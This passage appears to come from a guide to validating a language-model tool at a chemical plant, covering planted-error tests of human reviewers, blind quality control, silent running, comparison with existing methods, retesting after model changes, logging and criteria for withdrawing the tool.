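Planting an omission takes more care than deleting a line. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An engineer who deletes "stirrer stops" from a list of causes also has to check the safeguards and recommendations for mentions of the stirrer.

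A language model is a poor substitute for a person in this part of the test. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a note with an omission from the complete version. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. People may have less trouble with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

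The test also needs many correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. Errors should also be rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. If the plant puts its 60 errors into 120 outputs, reviewers will probably look more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

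### Keeping planted errors out of live records

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason to hide tests among ordinary cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts there completed 901 hidden test cases by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 of them, some because of neat handwriting on a form.

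The laboratory's quality team, which is separate from the analysts, prepares the test cases and aims for about 5% of the normal workload. Nobody else can see in the records system which cases are tests. Fingerprint tests stay in a local database under false names, and an internal list is used to keep test DNA profiles out of the national database. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. At a site with 2,000 outputs a year, planting errors at a 5% rate would give 100 a year, so a sample of 60 would take about seven months.

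Airports test baggage screeners with software that projects a picture of a weapon onto the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners at one airport caught 88% of these projected threats, but they rated 34% of the images as unrealistic in some way, which could make the threats easier to spot (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A chemical plant can partly avoid this problem by inserting errors that the model really made during testing into the work its reviewers check.

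For a desk review, the planted error should exist only in a copy inside the review software, with an identifier that the reviewer can't see. The software must block the export of anything with that identifier, so that approving the copy doesn't release it. Once the reviewer decides, the software should reveal the error and present the original output for a proper review. Somebody other than the person who planted the errors should then check that none have reached the design basis, trip settings or procedures. The copies must also stay out of the document store that the model searches, or the model could later retrieve a planted 190 °C from what looks like an approved record.

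Operators should encounter planted errors in a training simulator, not in a working control room, where they might act on one before anyone could tell them it was planted.

### Silent running and the best existing method

After these tests, the plant can run the tool silently alongside its existing practice. The tool receives real questions and live readings, but the people doing the work can't see its answers. A silent run shows whether the test cases resembled real use, how long answers take, and how often the tool proposes action when nothing is wrong. One engineer not involved in the work should read the answers promptly so that the plant can act on any genuine warning. At 2,000 outputs a year, collecting 3,000 would take 18 months, so silent running can only supplement the prepared cases.

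The plant should test the tool against the best method it has or could easily get. In Kim's experiment, a specialist's advice made the language models much more accurate, but the specialist alone was more accurate than the advised models. Siddique argues for qualifying the whole workflow, including the people, instead of the tool alone. For a hazard study, that means comparing a team that uses the model with an equally good team that works the same number of hours without it.

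The plant should test the existing method and the new one on the same cases. Suppose the existing method gets 170 of 200 right and the new one gets 178, correcting 14 errors and introducing 6. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The plant should also examine the six new errors, since one missed runaway reaction could outweigh all 14 corrections.

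The plant can then release the tool in stages. It might start with one task on one unit, with a person checking every output, and later move to more units or a lighter check on outputs that are easy to undo. The plant should decide beforehand how many cases and what results each stage requires, because otherwise a few good weeks may seem like enough.

### Retesting, logging and withdrawing the tool

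The results apply only to the combination of model, settings, documents and people that the plant tested.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, reasoning setting or prompt | All the model's test cases |
| New or revised documents | Cases that depend on them, including those whose answer was "unknown" |
| Change to the plant | The experts' answers first, then every case the change affects |
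| New reviewers or a new review screen | The planted-error test |

Settings that look minor can greatly affect a model's performance. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for 16 correct tries fell from 81% to 63%. A supplier can also replace a model without the user doing anything. Before the researchers' main evaluation, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

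A plant can watch for such changes by running the same 50 cases every week. If a model that used to pass them all starts failing 10% of the time, a weekly run will almost certainly show at least one error. If the failure rate rises only to 1%, a run has about a 40% chance of showing any error, so a weekly run with no errors can't replace a full retest after a known change.

The log should record, for every output, the question, the model version and settings, the documents retrieved and their revision numbers, and the complete answer. It should also contain the reviewer's independent answer, the decision, the time it took and where the plant used the result. If somebody later finds a wrong decomposition temperature, engineers can trace every alarm, trip and procedure that relied on it.

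If a dangerous error gets past a reviewer, the plant should immediately suspend the tool for that task until it has found the cause and checked earlier outputs for the same mistake. The plant should also set a limit in advance for dangerous errors that reviewers catch. If the accepted rate is 1 in 1,000 outputs, a tool meeting that rate would produce three or more in 500 only about 1.4% of the time, so the plant should withdraw the tool if it reaches three. It should also withdraw the tool if reviewers fall below their required catch rate, the supplier won't disclose model changes, or a better method becomes available. Withdrawal is practical only if engineers have kept using the old method often enough to return to it the same day.
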